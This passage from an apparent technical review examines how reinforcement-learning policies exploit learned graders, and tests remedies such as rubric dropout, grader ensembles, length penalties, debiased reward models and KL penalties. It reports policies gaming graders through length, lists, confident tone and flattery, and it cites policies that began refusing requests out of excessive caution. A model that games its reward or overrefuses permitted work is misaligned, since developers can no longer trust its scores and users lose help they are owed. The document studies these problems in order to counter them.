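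A held-out grader gradually loses its independence if developers use its scores to make decisions. Suppose they save 19 checkpoints, all equally good, and release the one with the highest held-out score. If the scoring errors are independent, the chosen checkpoint will look about 1.8 standard errors better than it is. Scoring that checkpoint again on new questions removes this inflation.

If a held-out grader consistently overrates a certain kind of answer, using new questions does not help. Choosing checkpoints by its scores then favours those that write more such answers, much as best-of-N selection favours overrated answers. Choosing once among 19 checkpoints applies far less selection pressure than thousands of training updates. But developers may use the same held-out panel to choose rubrics, training graders and settings over many runs, and each choice can favour policies that happen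 to exploit the panel.

Plesner and colleagues recommended Gemma 4 26B because its policies had the highest average scores from the golden verifiers. They used the same scores to calculate that it achieved 95 per cent of the available improvement, so that figure is probably somewhat optimistic. Their alternative was to choose the cheapest grader with at least 80 per cent accuracy against a golden verifier, without considering the policies' results. That grader achieved 82 per cent of the available improvement on average, and only 46 per cent on the full set of medical tasks. The researchers identified both choices after the experiments and say that neither is a proven rule for new settings. A stricter test would be to choose the grader using two subjects and measure its policies on the third.

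Developers can use the self-internalisation gap to choose a checkpoint without consulting the panel. If they have no such signal, they can use one held-out grader to choose the checkpoint and report the score from another that has not influenced any of their earlier decisions, preferably one from a different developer.

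## Does randomising what is graded help?

A held-out grader can reveal that a policy is exploiting its training grader, but it does not stop the exploitation. With structural randomisation, developers try to make exploitation less rewarding by randomly varying what they grade, or the form in which they grade it, so that no single pattern earns a reward every time. They can do this in four ways, which have been tested with different kinds of evidence.

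| What varies | When it varies | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which rubric criteria count | While training the policy | Reinforcement learning |
| The form or order of the answers | Just before grading | Routine use against order effects |
| Lengths, positions and surface features | While training the grader | Fixed synthetic tasks for positions, policy optimisation for surface features |
| Which graders give the score | While training the policy | Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning, with scores combined instead of sampled |

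### Scoring answers on part of the rubric

Suppose a policy learns to open every answer with a neat summary, and the judge accepts this as meeting the criterion "well organised" whatever the rest of the answer contains. Under a fixed rubric, the summary earns credit at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* tests a simple remedy, which is to drop a random share f of the rubric's criteria at each step and compute the reward from the rest:

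proxy reward = (weight of kept criteria that the judge marks as met) / (weight of all kept criteria)

The method always keeps at least three criteria. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so dropout adds no grading cost.

Within a step, all the answers to a prompt share the same selection of criteria, called a mask. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, and two answers each meet only the first three. If one answer's reward used the first three criteria and the other's used the last three, they would score 1 and 0, and GRPO would reinforce one and discourage the other although they are equally good. A shared mask gives them the same score. It also makes the reward's denominator the same for the whole group, so it cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

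Dropout hardly changes which answers the reward favours on average. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability f, an answer's expected lead over its group, before GRPO's division, shrinks by the factor 1 − f. The lead also becomes noisier, with a variance of

f(1 − f) × Σ w²δ²

where w is a criterion's weight and δ is the answer's verdict on it (1 or 0) minus the group's average verdict. Suppose half of the group meets each criterion. An answer can lead the group average by 4 points by meeting one criterion worth 8 points, or by meeting eight criteria worth 1 point each. At f = 50 per cent, the expected lead is 2 points either way, but its standard deviation is 2 with the single criterion and 0.7 with the eight.

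The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of single-criterion tricks more than it slows broad improvement, though they call this only an intuition. The noise would not help against an answer so long that the judge accepts every criterion without noticing what is missing, because such an answer scores 1 under every mask.

### What dropout changed in training

The researchers trained policies of three sizes on medical and science questions, using rubrics with nearly 30 criteria on average. GPT-4o-mini graded answers during training. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded answers to separate test questions using the full rubrics. The table shows Claude's scores, averaged over steps 400 to 600.

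| Subject | Policy parameters | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical | 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping half of the criteria brought no gain for the smallest policy on medical questions. The other medical gains are uncertain because nearly every figure comes from a single run. The researchers repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half of the criteria dropped, and the repeat scored 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The two runs used the same settings but differed by 3.1 points, more than any medical gain in the table. The largest science gains, of 5 to 7 points, are less likely to be due to chance.

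In the science runs with 8 billion parameters, Claude's score peaked near step 200. By step 600, it had fallen 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 points with 30 per cent dropped and 16.4 points with 50 per cent dropped, so dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The researchers continued the run without dropout and the run with 50 per cent dropout until they had made two full passes through the data, and the gap between them remained.

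Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the best dropout run's average late in training. Dropout barely raised the peaks, so it is mainly useful to developers who cannot tell when the peak has passed. They could not have told from the training reward, which stayed between 94.8 and 96.3 per cent in all three runs.

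Dropout reduced exploitation, but much of it remained at step 600. GPT-4o-mini accepted 88 to 90 per cent of the science criteria in each of these runs. The share that it accepted but Claude rejected was 43.4 per cent without dropout and 34.7 per cent with half of the criteria dropped. The policies trained with dropout gained most on criteria that required comparisons, limitations or likely impact, and less on those that required examples.

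Late in the science run without dropout, every answer reached the length limit, so some of the fall in Claude's score may reflect unfinished answers. Much of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists. The experiment does not show whether GPT-4o-mini became less reliable beyond a certain length.

The researchers also tried other dropout rates for the largest medical policy. Runs with rates of 20 to 50 per cent scored 0.4 to 2.0 points above the run without dropout. The run at 60 per cent scored 0.5 points below it, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. A method that instead gave more weight to criteria on which the group's answers differed scored 1.2 points below the run without dropout. All these differences are smaller than the gap between the two identical runs.

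### Dropping similar criteria together

Rubrics often state a requirement more than once. One medical rubric, about an elbow injury in young children, had three criteria requiring the answer to say that the injury becomes rare after about age five. If the method drops each criterion independently with probability f, a requirement repeated in r criteria disappears entirely with probability fʳ. For three criteria at f = 50 per cent, that probability is 12.5 per cent, so a trick that satisfies all three still earns credit in seven steps out of eight.

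Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops or keeps each group as a whole. The requirement then disappears with probability f, or half the time in this example. The grouping relies on text similarity, so criteria that reward the same behaviour in different words can end up in separate groups.

With half of the rubric dropped, Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six combinations of subject and policy size. The largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, is doubtful. The researchers ran each method twice for that policy and compared the later runs, but in the earlier runs independent dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1. Block Dropout's lead in all five other comparisons still suggests a small benefit.

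### Changing the form of an answer before grading

Rubric Dropout changes which criteria earn credit, but the judge still reads the same text. Developers can instead change the text before grading it, for example by removing bold type, rewording sentences or reordering independent points. If a grader gives higher scores for bold type, removing it prevents the policy from reliably earning that bonus.

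Order is the simplest case, because a grader that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, randomly swapped the answers and their labels when training such a grader, so that position could not predict the winner. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, gave their evaluation judge each pair in both orders, collected eight verdicts per order and took the majority. Both studies took these precautions against a known, fixed preference, and neither used them to test whether reformatting slows a policy's exploitation of the grader.

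Changing an answer's form can also help diagnose a grader. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) describes stress tests by Akter and colleagues that change answers in controlled ways to separate improvements in content from features that merely raise the score.

Reformatting should help less with long, wrong arguments, because a 300-step solution still has 300 steps to check after its headings are removed. A summary would be shorter, but the model that writes it might omit or repair the faulty step, and the policy would then earn credit for reasoning it did not produce.

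### Training a grader for unfamiliar lengths

Without a code for each token's position, a transformer could not tell the order of the words. If its training texts have at most 40 tokens, the codes for positions past 40 are new to it when it reads a longer text. Researchers have mainly blamed these codes for transformers' failures on longer sequences, according to *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024).

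In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on the codes for later positions without using longer texts. At each training step, they drew random positions between 1 and 2,048 and sorted them. A five-token input might get positions 12, 340, 871, 1,200 and 1,999 instead of 1 to 5. The network learns to rely on the order of the positions rather than their exact values.

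Networks trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens were tested on sequences of 41 to 500. Random positions raised average accuracy by 12 percentage points over 15 synthetic tasks. The results below are for one kind of position code, which records the distance between tokens. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each task.

| Task | Ordinary positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing symbol in a repeated string | 54.0% | 100.0% |
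| Reverse a string | 58.3% | 95.1% |
| Add two binary numbers | 54.3% | 64.5% |
| Decide whether a count is odd or even | 51.8% | 52.2% |

Each figure is for the best of 30 trained networks, so a typical network would do worse. The last task is essentially the earlier problem of judging a sign after many multiplications by −1. A network can solve it without knowing any positions, so unfamiliar positions cannot be the only cause of failure. Another possible cause, mentioned by Ruoss and colleagues, is that a network's attention becomes less focused as the sequence grows.

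Their method also requires developers to know the maximum length in advance. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) draw positions from a continuous range instead of a fixed set of whole numbers. They report better results on unseen lengths and on commonsense reasoning tests.

None of these experiments trained a grader or let a policy search for its remaining errors. Ruoss and colleagues also note that training on short sequences is enough only if the longer ones have the same structure. A long solution may break this condition, for example by returning to an assumption it made 200 steps earlier. A grader could then handle every position without having learned to check such an argument.

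### Breaking the link between style and labels

A grader can also learn shortcuts, such as length, from its training comparisons. Liu and colleagues weaken such shortcuts by adding comparisons with answers to other prompts.

Suppose one prompt asks how to cook pasta and another asks about income tax. For the pasta prompt, even a short, mediocre pasta answer should beat a long, polished tax answer, and two tax answers should tie even if they differ greatly in length or layout. With enough of these comparisons, length and layout no longer predict the winner, and the developers do not have to list every surface feature in advance.

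Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary grader on 700,000 comparisons. They then generated additional comparisons, kept those that the ordinary grader judged poorly, and trained a second grader on the combined 2.4 million. They tested each grader by best-of-N selection and by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on answer pairs it had ranked. The win rates below are AlpacaEval's length-corrected figures.

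| Optimisation | Win rate, ordinary grader | Win rate, new grader | Answer length, ordinary grader | Answer length, new grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 36.9% | 47.7% | 3,072 characters | 1,770 characters |
| Best of 64 | 40.5% | 62.8% | 2,992 characters | 1,770 characters |
| DPO | 33.5% | 52.5% | 2,416 characters | 1,723 characters |

They also planted a shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning answers in the training data. They then added the phrase to random candidate answers, and best-of-N selection chose those answers less often with the new grader than with the ordinary one. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also found this kind of added training data effective.

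However, the new grader was worse at judging reasoning. Its accuracy on mathematics and code fell from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent, although its average over all subjects rose from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. Training a grader to reject a tax answer to a pasta question teaches it to check relevance, but a wrong proof can still be relevant to its question. The method therefore addresses a fixed preference for style, but these results do not show that it makes a grader reliable on longer arguments.

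### Independent and shared errors among several graders

Using several graders can help if they make different mistakes. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The invented example below applies each method to two bad answers, with four graders and a penalty of half the variance. The entries are errors, so zero means an accurate score.

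| Answer | Errors of the four graders | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated by one grader | +4, 0, 0, 0 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Overrated by all four | +4, +4, +4, +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |

All three methods reduce the error that only one grader makes, and none reduces the error that all four share. Real graders usually fall between these extremes. If J graders have errors of equal variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the mean error is

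σ² × ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

If each grader's error has a standard deviation of 1, the mean error of four graders has a standard deviation of 0.5 when their errors are uncorrelated and 0.79 when each pair has a correlation of 0.5. With 100 graders at that correlation, it is still 0.71.

Selection magnifies whatever error remains. Afrin and Shihab show that, if the errors are roughly normally distributed, choosing the best of K answers overstates the winner's quality by at most s√(2 ln K) on average, where s is the standard deviation of the combined error. For K = 64, this limit is 2.9 times a single grader's standard deviation with one grader, 1.4 times with four graders whose errors are uncorrelated, and 2.3 times with four whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

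### How ensembles performed under optimisation

Coste and colleagues used a set-up much like Gao, Schulman and Hilton's, with a 7-billion-parameter gold grader in place of people. They trained five smaller graders on the same comparisons with different random seeds and, in some experiments, gave a quarter of the comparisons the wrong label. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 samples, selecting by the lowest score or with the variance penalty did not lead to overoptimisation, but selecting by the mean score did when the labels were noisy.

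In reinforcement learning, both cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, but they eliminated it only with a small KL penalty. A single grader needed a penalty 20 times as strong to prevent overoptimisation, and that stronger penalty noticeably lowered the policy's final gold score.

Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five graders from each. Ensembles of graders from different language models were more robust than ensembles of graders from the same one. With the largest graders, summaries selected by the mean score of an ensemble from different models won 90 per cent of comparisons, against 87.3 per cent for an ensemble from the same model and 85.3 per cent for a single grader.

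But some kinds of exploitation persisted even with diverse ensembles, because every grader in the ensemble had the same weakness. About half the answers from a policy trained to be helpful became lists, although lists made up only about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Policies trained to summarise well doubled the length of their summaries. Those trained to be factual wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

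Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the graders in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases similar to their training data, but may agree on wrong scores for cases far from it. Optimisation can move answers into a region where every grader extrapolates in the same wrong direction. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement would not reveal this error.

The results of Coste and colleagues, like those of Gao and colleagues, may understate this problem, because the smaller graders learned from the gold grader and may share its errors.

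Ensembles that use less compute may be more likely to share errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that put several output layers on one shared network or average the parameters of several graders. Eisenstein and colleagues found an advantage for separately trained language models, which suggests that these versions lose some robustness.

These experiments combined every grader's score on each answer. Developers could instead draw one grader at random for each group of answers, which would require fewer grading calls. All answers in a group would need the same grader, for the same reason that they need the same mask in Rubric Dropout. Over many updates, the reward would approximate the mean of the graders' scores, so an answer that all of them overrate would still receive a high reward. To use the lowest score or penalise disagreement, developers would have to run several graders on the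 same answer.

The training record is not enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that the graders' scores alone are also not enough to detect an error that every grader makes. If four graders all give an answer 8 points, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 4 with every grader overrating it by 4.

In one of their tests, four real graders were worth only about 1.5 graders with independent errors. That figure may be too low because they measured errors against another learned grader, and any random mistakes it made would look like errors that all four share.

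They also tested five graders on 120 grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, they used the graders' scores to pick one of 32 answers from a small language model. At least one of the 32 was correct on 44 problems. Picking by the best single grader's score gave a correct answer on 9 problems, by the mean of all five scores on 12, and by the lowest of the five on 13. These differences are too small to show that any way of combining the scores beats the mean. A small trial of DPO training was also inconclusive.

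## Do length penalties and debiased graders remove the problem or move it?

Many graders share a bias toward longer answers, and combining them does not remove it. Developers therefore often correct for length directly, either by reducing the reward for long answers or by changing the grader so that its score no longer depends on length. Either correction usually shortens the answers, but training may then reinforce another feature that the grader overrates.

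### Penalties on the reward

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed charge for each token:

new reward = proxy reward − λ × length

The length penalty applies to bad answers as well as good ones. Suppose GRPO samples four wrong answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and the grader gives each a 0. Without the penalty, all the advantages are zero and the group has no effect. With it, the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the policy learns to write shorter wrong answers. Reducing the penalty's coefficient λ does not change these numbers, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

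*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that subtracted penalties quickly shortened answers and lowered the task reward at every value of λ it tried. Some methods avoid this by penalising only correct answers, but they need a reward that is simply right or wrong. The paper's own method, group-relative rescaling, also works with graded scores. It multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

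new reward = proxy reward × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

A wrong answer that scores 0 still scores 0 at any length. If α is 0.2, an answer of average length keeps 83 per cent of its reward, and one three times as long keeps 62.5 per cent.

The table compares policies after 800 updates on mathematics. AIME 2024 is a set of competition problems, and MATH500 is an easier set.

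| Training | AIME 2024 score | Tokens | MATH500 score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Penalty above about 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Group-relative rescaling | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

Rescaling shortened the answers without lowering accuracy, while the fixed limit hurt performance on hard problems that need long solutions. But the reward for these policies came from checking the final answer, so the results do not show what happens with a learned grader. The paper also reports on a chat policy trained against a reward model. With rescaling, that policy's answers grew moderately, then became shorter as training continued. The policy matched plain GRPO's gain in reward with significantly fewer tokens on average.

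Rescaled rewards can still favor a wrong answer when the grader makes a mistake. Suppose the grader gives 1.0 to a wrong answer three times the average length and 0.7 to a correct answer of average length. With α = 0.2, the rescaled rewards are 0.63 and 0.58, so the wrong answer still wins. The formula also sets no absolute limit on length. Answers in a group where all are 3,000 words long get the same factor as answers in a group where all are 300 words long.

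The formula also requires rewards that are never negative. Multiplying a score of −2 by 0.625 raises it to −1.25, so the formula would favor longer answers among those with negative scores. A reward model trained on preference data has an arbitrary zero point, so developers must first convert its scores to a positive scale.

### Graders that separate length from quality

ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model to produce two outputs, one correlated with answer length and one uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the first and train the policy on the second. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method brought the reward's correlation with length close to zero on held-out answers and largely preserved accuracy. Policies trained with ODIN also scored better than ordinary ones at the same answer length.

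ODIN measures the link with length by the Pearson correlation, which detects only a straight-line trend. A grader that favours medium-length answers over both short and long ones can have a correlation of zero. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore fit a curve instead. They first train an ordinary reward model. A small network then sees only the length of each answer and learns to predict the reward model's score. Finally, they retrain the reward model to minimise

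preference loss + | correlation between its score and the length-based prediction |

The preference loss keeps the reward model's rankings close to the human labels, and a second term penalises any part of the score that length alone could predict. The reward model and the network that predicts its scores from length take turns training, eight steps each, so that the predictions stay current as the reward model changes.

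The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. The table compares four reward models built from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The win rates are AlpacaEval's length-corrected figures against the starting policy.

| Grader | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when they preferred the shorter | Win rate, best of 8 | Win rate, DPO | Tokens after DPO |
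|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Subtracted penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 62.2% | 174 |

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.8 per cent, but the fitted curve made the grader's accuracy more even across long and short winning answers. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers, for example when they ask for detail. Removing all dependence on length would therefore also remove some useful information.

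Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) leave the trained grader unchanged and subtract from its scores a curve fitted to those scores at each length. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) add counterfactual preference pairs to the grader's training data. Lamparth and colleagues report that this raised the length-corrected win rate of a policy trained with PPO from 19.0 to 37.2 per cent.

### A correction that works only on the audit set

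All these methods estimate the effect of length from a particular set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues analyse the consequences with a simplified correction. They choose a list of features, such as length, expressed confidence and agreement with the user, and find the weights that best predict the grader's score on the audit distribution:

proxy reward ≈ g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + g₃ × agreement + …

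The weight g₁ is the grader's reliance on length. The correction, called a projection, subtracts that part of the score:

new reward = proxy reward − g₁ × length

Repeating the fit on the same answers now gives a weight of exactly zero on length and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the correction passes this test by construction. But the weights were fitted to one set of answers, and the trained policy produces a different set. Repeating the fit on the policy's answers can give a nonzero weight on length if the score depends on features missing from the fit or varies nonlinearly with length.

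For example, suppose a grader adds one point per 400 words to answers of up to 800 words, so the developers subtract one point per 400 words from every answer. A 3,000-word answer then loses 7.5 points. If the grader's bonus stopped growing at 800 words, it is only 2 points, and the corrected score is 5.5 points too low. If the bonus grew faster beyond 800 words and reached 10 points, the corrected score is 2.5 points too high. A fitted curve follows bends within the range of its data, but it has to be extrapolated for answers longer than any it was fitted to. The curves that Zhao and colleagues show end at 300 tokens.

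An extrapolation blind spot is even harder to correct. A grader with one may show no preference for length within its tested range, in which case a correction fitted there would subtract nothing. If developers instead fitted the correction to 3,000-word answers, it would lower the scores of right and wrong answers of that length by the same amount. The policy might then write fewer answers of that length, but the grader would be no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

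There is some direct evidence that reliance on length returns after training. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to DPO, which uses the trained policy's own probabilities to define an implicit reward, and answers became shorter. But Lamparth and colleagues report that, on the trained policies' own answers, length still explained 19 to 37 per cent of the variation in the implicit reward in 11 of the 12 penalised settings.

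### Comparing answers to different prompts

A length correction can also fail because it fits one trend to answers from different prompts. Suppose two answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and both score 1, while two answers to another have 500 and 600 words and both score 3. The grader does not favour the longer answer to either prompt. But across all four answers, the score rises by about 0.47 points per 100 words, and subtracting that trend gives the shorter answer to each prompt the higher score. Best-of-N and GRPO compare only answers to the same prompt, so the correction biases them towards shorter answers.

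Lamparth and colleagues found this problem when they tested the method of Huang, Qiu and colleagues on five reward models, each choosing among 64 answers per prompt. On chat prompts, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. After the correction, four of the five models favoured shorter answers on chat prompts, while all five favoured longer ones on mathematics problems.

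The correction mostly did little damage. On mathematics, the share of one grader's choices that were correct fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent, while the share for each of the others changed by less than one percentage point. On chat prompts, the answers chosen after the correction won between 48.2 and 51.2 per cent of comparisons with those chosen before it.

A different method did better on chat prompts. It estimates the effect of length from long and short answers to the same prompt, then removes the corresponding direction from the grader's internal representation. For all five graders, this reduced the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt. It also improved the chosen answers for four of them, but the fifth grader's choices won only 46.2 per cent of comparisons. Three of this method's developers also wrote *Reward Bias Substitution*, so an independent comparison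 would be useful.

### Why audit scores cannot identify the outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing policies trained with and without it, checking whether the average true reward changed and whether any other spurious feature did. A feature is spurious if, on the audit distribution, it adds no information about the true reward once the prompt and the other features are known.

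| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They prove that, in general, no score computed only from the audit distribution can separate success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the developers know the true reward of every audited answer. Adding more answers or more kinds of test does not help if none of the answers come from the trained policies.

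The proof uses three features that are independent on the audit distribution, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. The grader's score is their sum, and the true reward is quality alone. The correction removes length, so the new score is confidence plus quality. Only the starting policy varies.

Suppose each feature has a variance of 1 among the starting policy's answers. When the grader rewards length, training also increases any feature that is positively correlated with length in those answers. Removing length from the score removes this side effect, so average quality falls by the correlation between length and quality divided by β, or rises if the correlation is negative. The same formula applies to confidence, using its own correlation with length. The table uses β = 1.

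| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit results are identical in all four cases because the audited answers and their scores never change. The outcome still depends on the starting policy, even though length has no effect on the corrected score anywhere.

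The example also shows a weakness in the definition of substitution, which counts any change in another spurious feature. In the third row, confidence falls, so the policy has less of both biases but is still worse. This does not affect the theorem. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the audit would look the same.

The theorem shows that audits can mislead but does not establish how often they do. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models, in which the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy results was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Audit scores are therefore informative but far from decisive. The proof also requires the audited answers to follow a different distribution from the starting policy's answers. If the audited answers come from the starting policy,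 developers can weight each one by e^(r/β), as in the KL formula, to estimate the trained policy's averages. This estimate becomes unreliable if training favours answers that are rare in the sample.

Audits that look only at rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on training as doubling β. A correction that shrinks the scores can therefore change the trained policy without changing the grader's accuracy.

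A companion theorem states that measuring the true reward and every listed spurious feature on both trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, the true reward is hard to measure, and the list may omit a feature that training exploits.

### Shorter answers and more mistakes

Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty in GRPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against an 8-billion-parameter reward model for 600 steps and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. They then asked the policies trivia questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right.

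| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Trivia accuracy was lower with the larger length penalty (95 per cent interval 29 to 52 per cent) than without a penalty (53 to 58 per cent). The policy's stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The runs without a penalty stayed close to the original model, so the penalty caused the harm. The results with the smaller penalty were too uncertain to show whether it had an effect.

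Lamparth and colleagues describe this as harmful substitution, from length to confidence. Reward models tend to score confident answers above hedged ones, and a length penalty discourages the extra words that hedging needs. But confidence rose only slightly. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from the fall in accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward model relied more on confidence when it scored the trained policy's answers. A strong penalty may instead have damaged the answers and raised confidence as a side effect, which would be closer to overcorrection.

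Miao and colleagues (2025) trained policies using PPO with a length penalty. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and they began refusing requests out of excessive caution. The policies seem to have switched from exploiting length to exploiting a different feature, but Miao and colleagues gave only examples of the refusals and did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

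Penalising one feature does not necessarily make a policy substitute another that correlates with it. In 14,375 model responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, Lamparth and colleagues found that responses endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than others, after adjusting for the model and prompt. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery, but in the GRPO runs it did not significantly change how often policies abandoned correct answers when a user objected.

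### How much the reported gains prove

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none had enough evidence to certify that the correction had succeeded. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the reviewers' own re-tests. Twelve others reported better results from trained policies or best-of-N selection but did not measure enough other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the policy's answers had become.

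Developers can fairly reply that their policies improved. Zhao and colleagues report that the policy trained with the fitted curve won more length-corrected comparisons and that its score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose from 4.44 to 4.82 out of 10. Developers might reasonably accept a slight increase in another bias if overall quality rose. Most also had no reason to report every measurement the theorem requires, so the lack of certification does not show that a method failed.

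The strength of this evidence depends on how the policy was optimised. In their best-of-N test, Zhao and colleagues chose among eight answers, which allows a KL divergence of only about 1.2. For DPO, their grader relabelled 8,000 existing pairs of answers and never scored anything the policy wrote during training, so the policy could not find new errors in the corrected grader. A policy trained with GRPO can find such errors, and Lamparth and colleagues report that the fitted curve raised the length-corrected win rate with GRPO too, with shorter answers. But Zhao and colleagues gave no margins of error for these gains and did not measure other spurious features.

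Some tests with PPO also found gains. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) let the weight on length depend on the prompt, so that a request for detail could still get a long answer. Their policy won 37 per cent of comparisons with an ordinary one and lost 28 per cent. A policy trained with their own version of ODIN won 28 per cent and lost 31 per cent but, unlike ODIN's developers, they did not compare the policies at matched lengths.

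The measures of quality also have gaps. In the GRPO experiment, multiple-choice accuracy held steady while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points, so a paper that reported only multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the harm. Length-corrected win rates do not fully remove the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which one model's corrected win rate varied between 23 and 29 per cent depending on how long its answers were asked to be.

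They recommend testing each corrected grader by best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run, using at least two starting policies and tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user. This test could detect a policy switching from exploiting one tracked feature to exploiting another. It would reveal a grader's blind spot for long reasoning only if the policies could write long answers, and the GRPO experiment limited answers to 256 tokens.

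## Does keeping the policy close to familiar answers, or retraining the grader, work?

Length penalties and debiased graders change an answer's score. Developers can also try to keep the policy to answers that the grader judges accurately, or retrain the grader to judge the policy's new answers too.

### What a KL penalty limits

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that implementations of the KL penalty usually add the grader's score at the end of the answer but subtract a penalty for divergence at each token. That penalty is β times the log-ratio of the token's probabilities under the current and starting policies.

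The KL penalty does not depend on the grader's training data. For example, a grader might be trained on answers of up to 800 words, while the starting policy exceeds 800 words 1 per cent of the time. If the trained policy always exceeds 800 words but otherwise writes its long answers as before, the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. If another policy keeps to 300 tokens but adopts a new style, with an average log-ratio of 0.1 per token, the divergence is 30. The grader may judge that style well if its training data included answers by other models that write that way. The penalty would then be more than six times as large for the harmless change in style as for the dangerous change in length.

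A policy can move far from the reward data without harm. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a summarisation policy against a pessimistic reward model without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the dataset, as measured by KL divergence, but still performed well.

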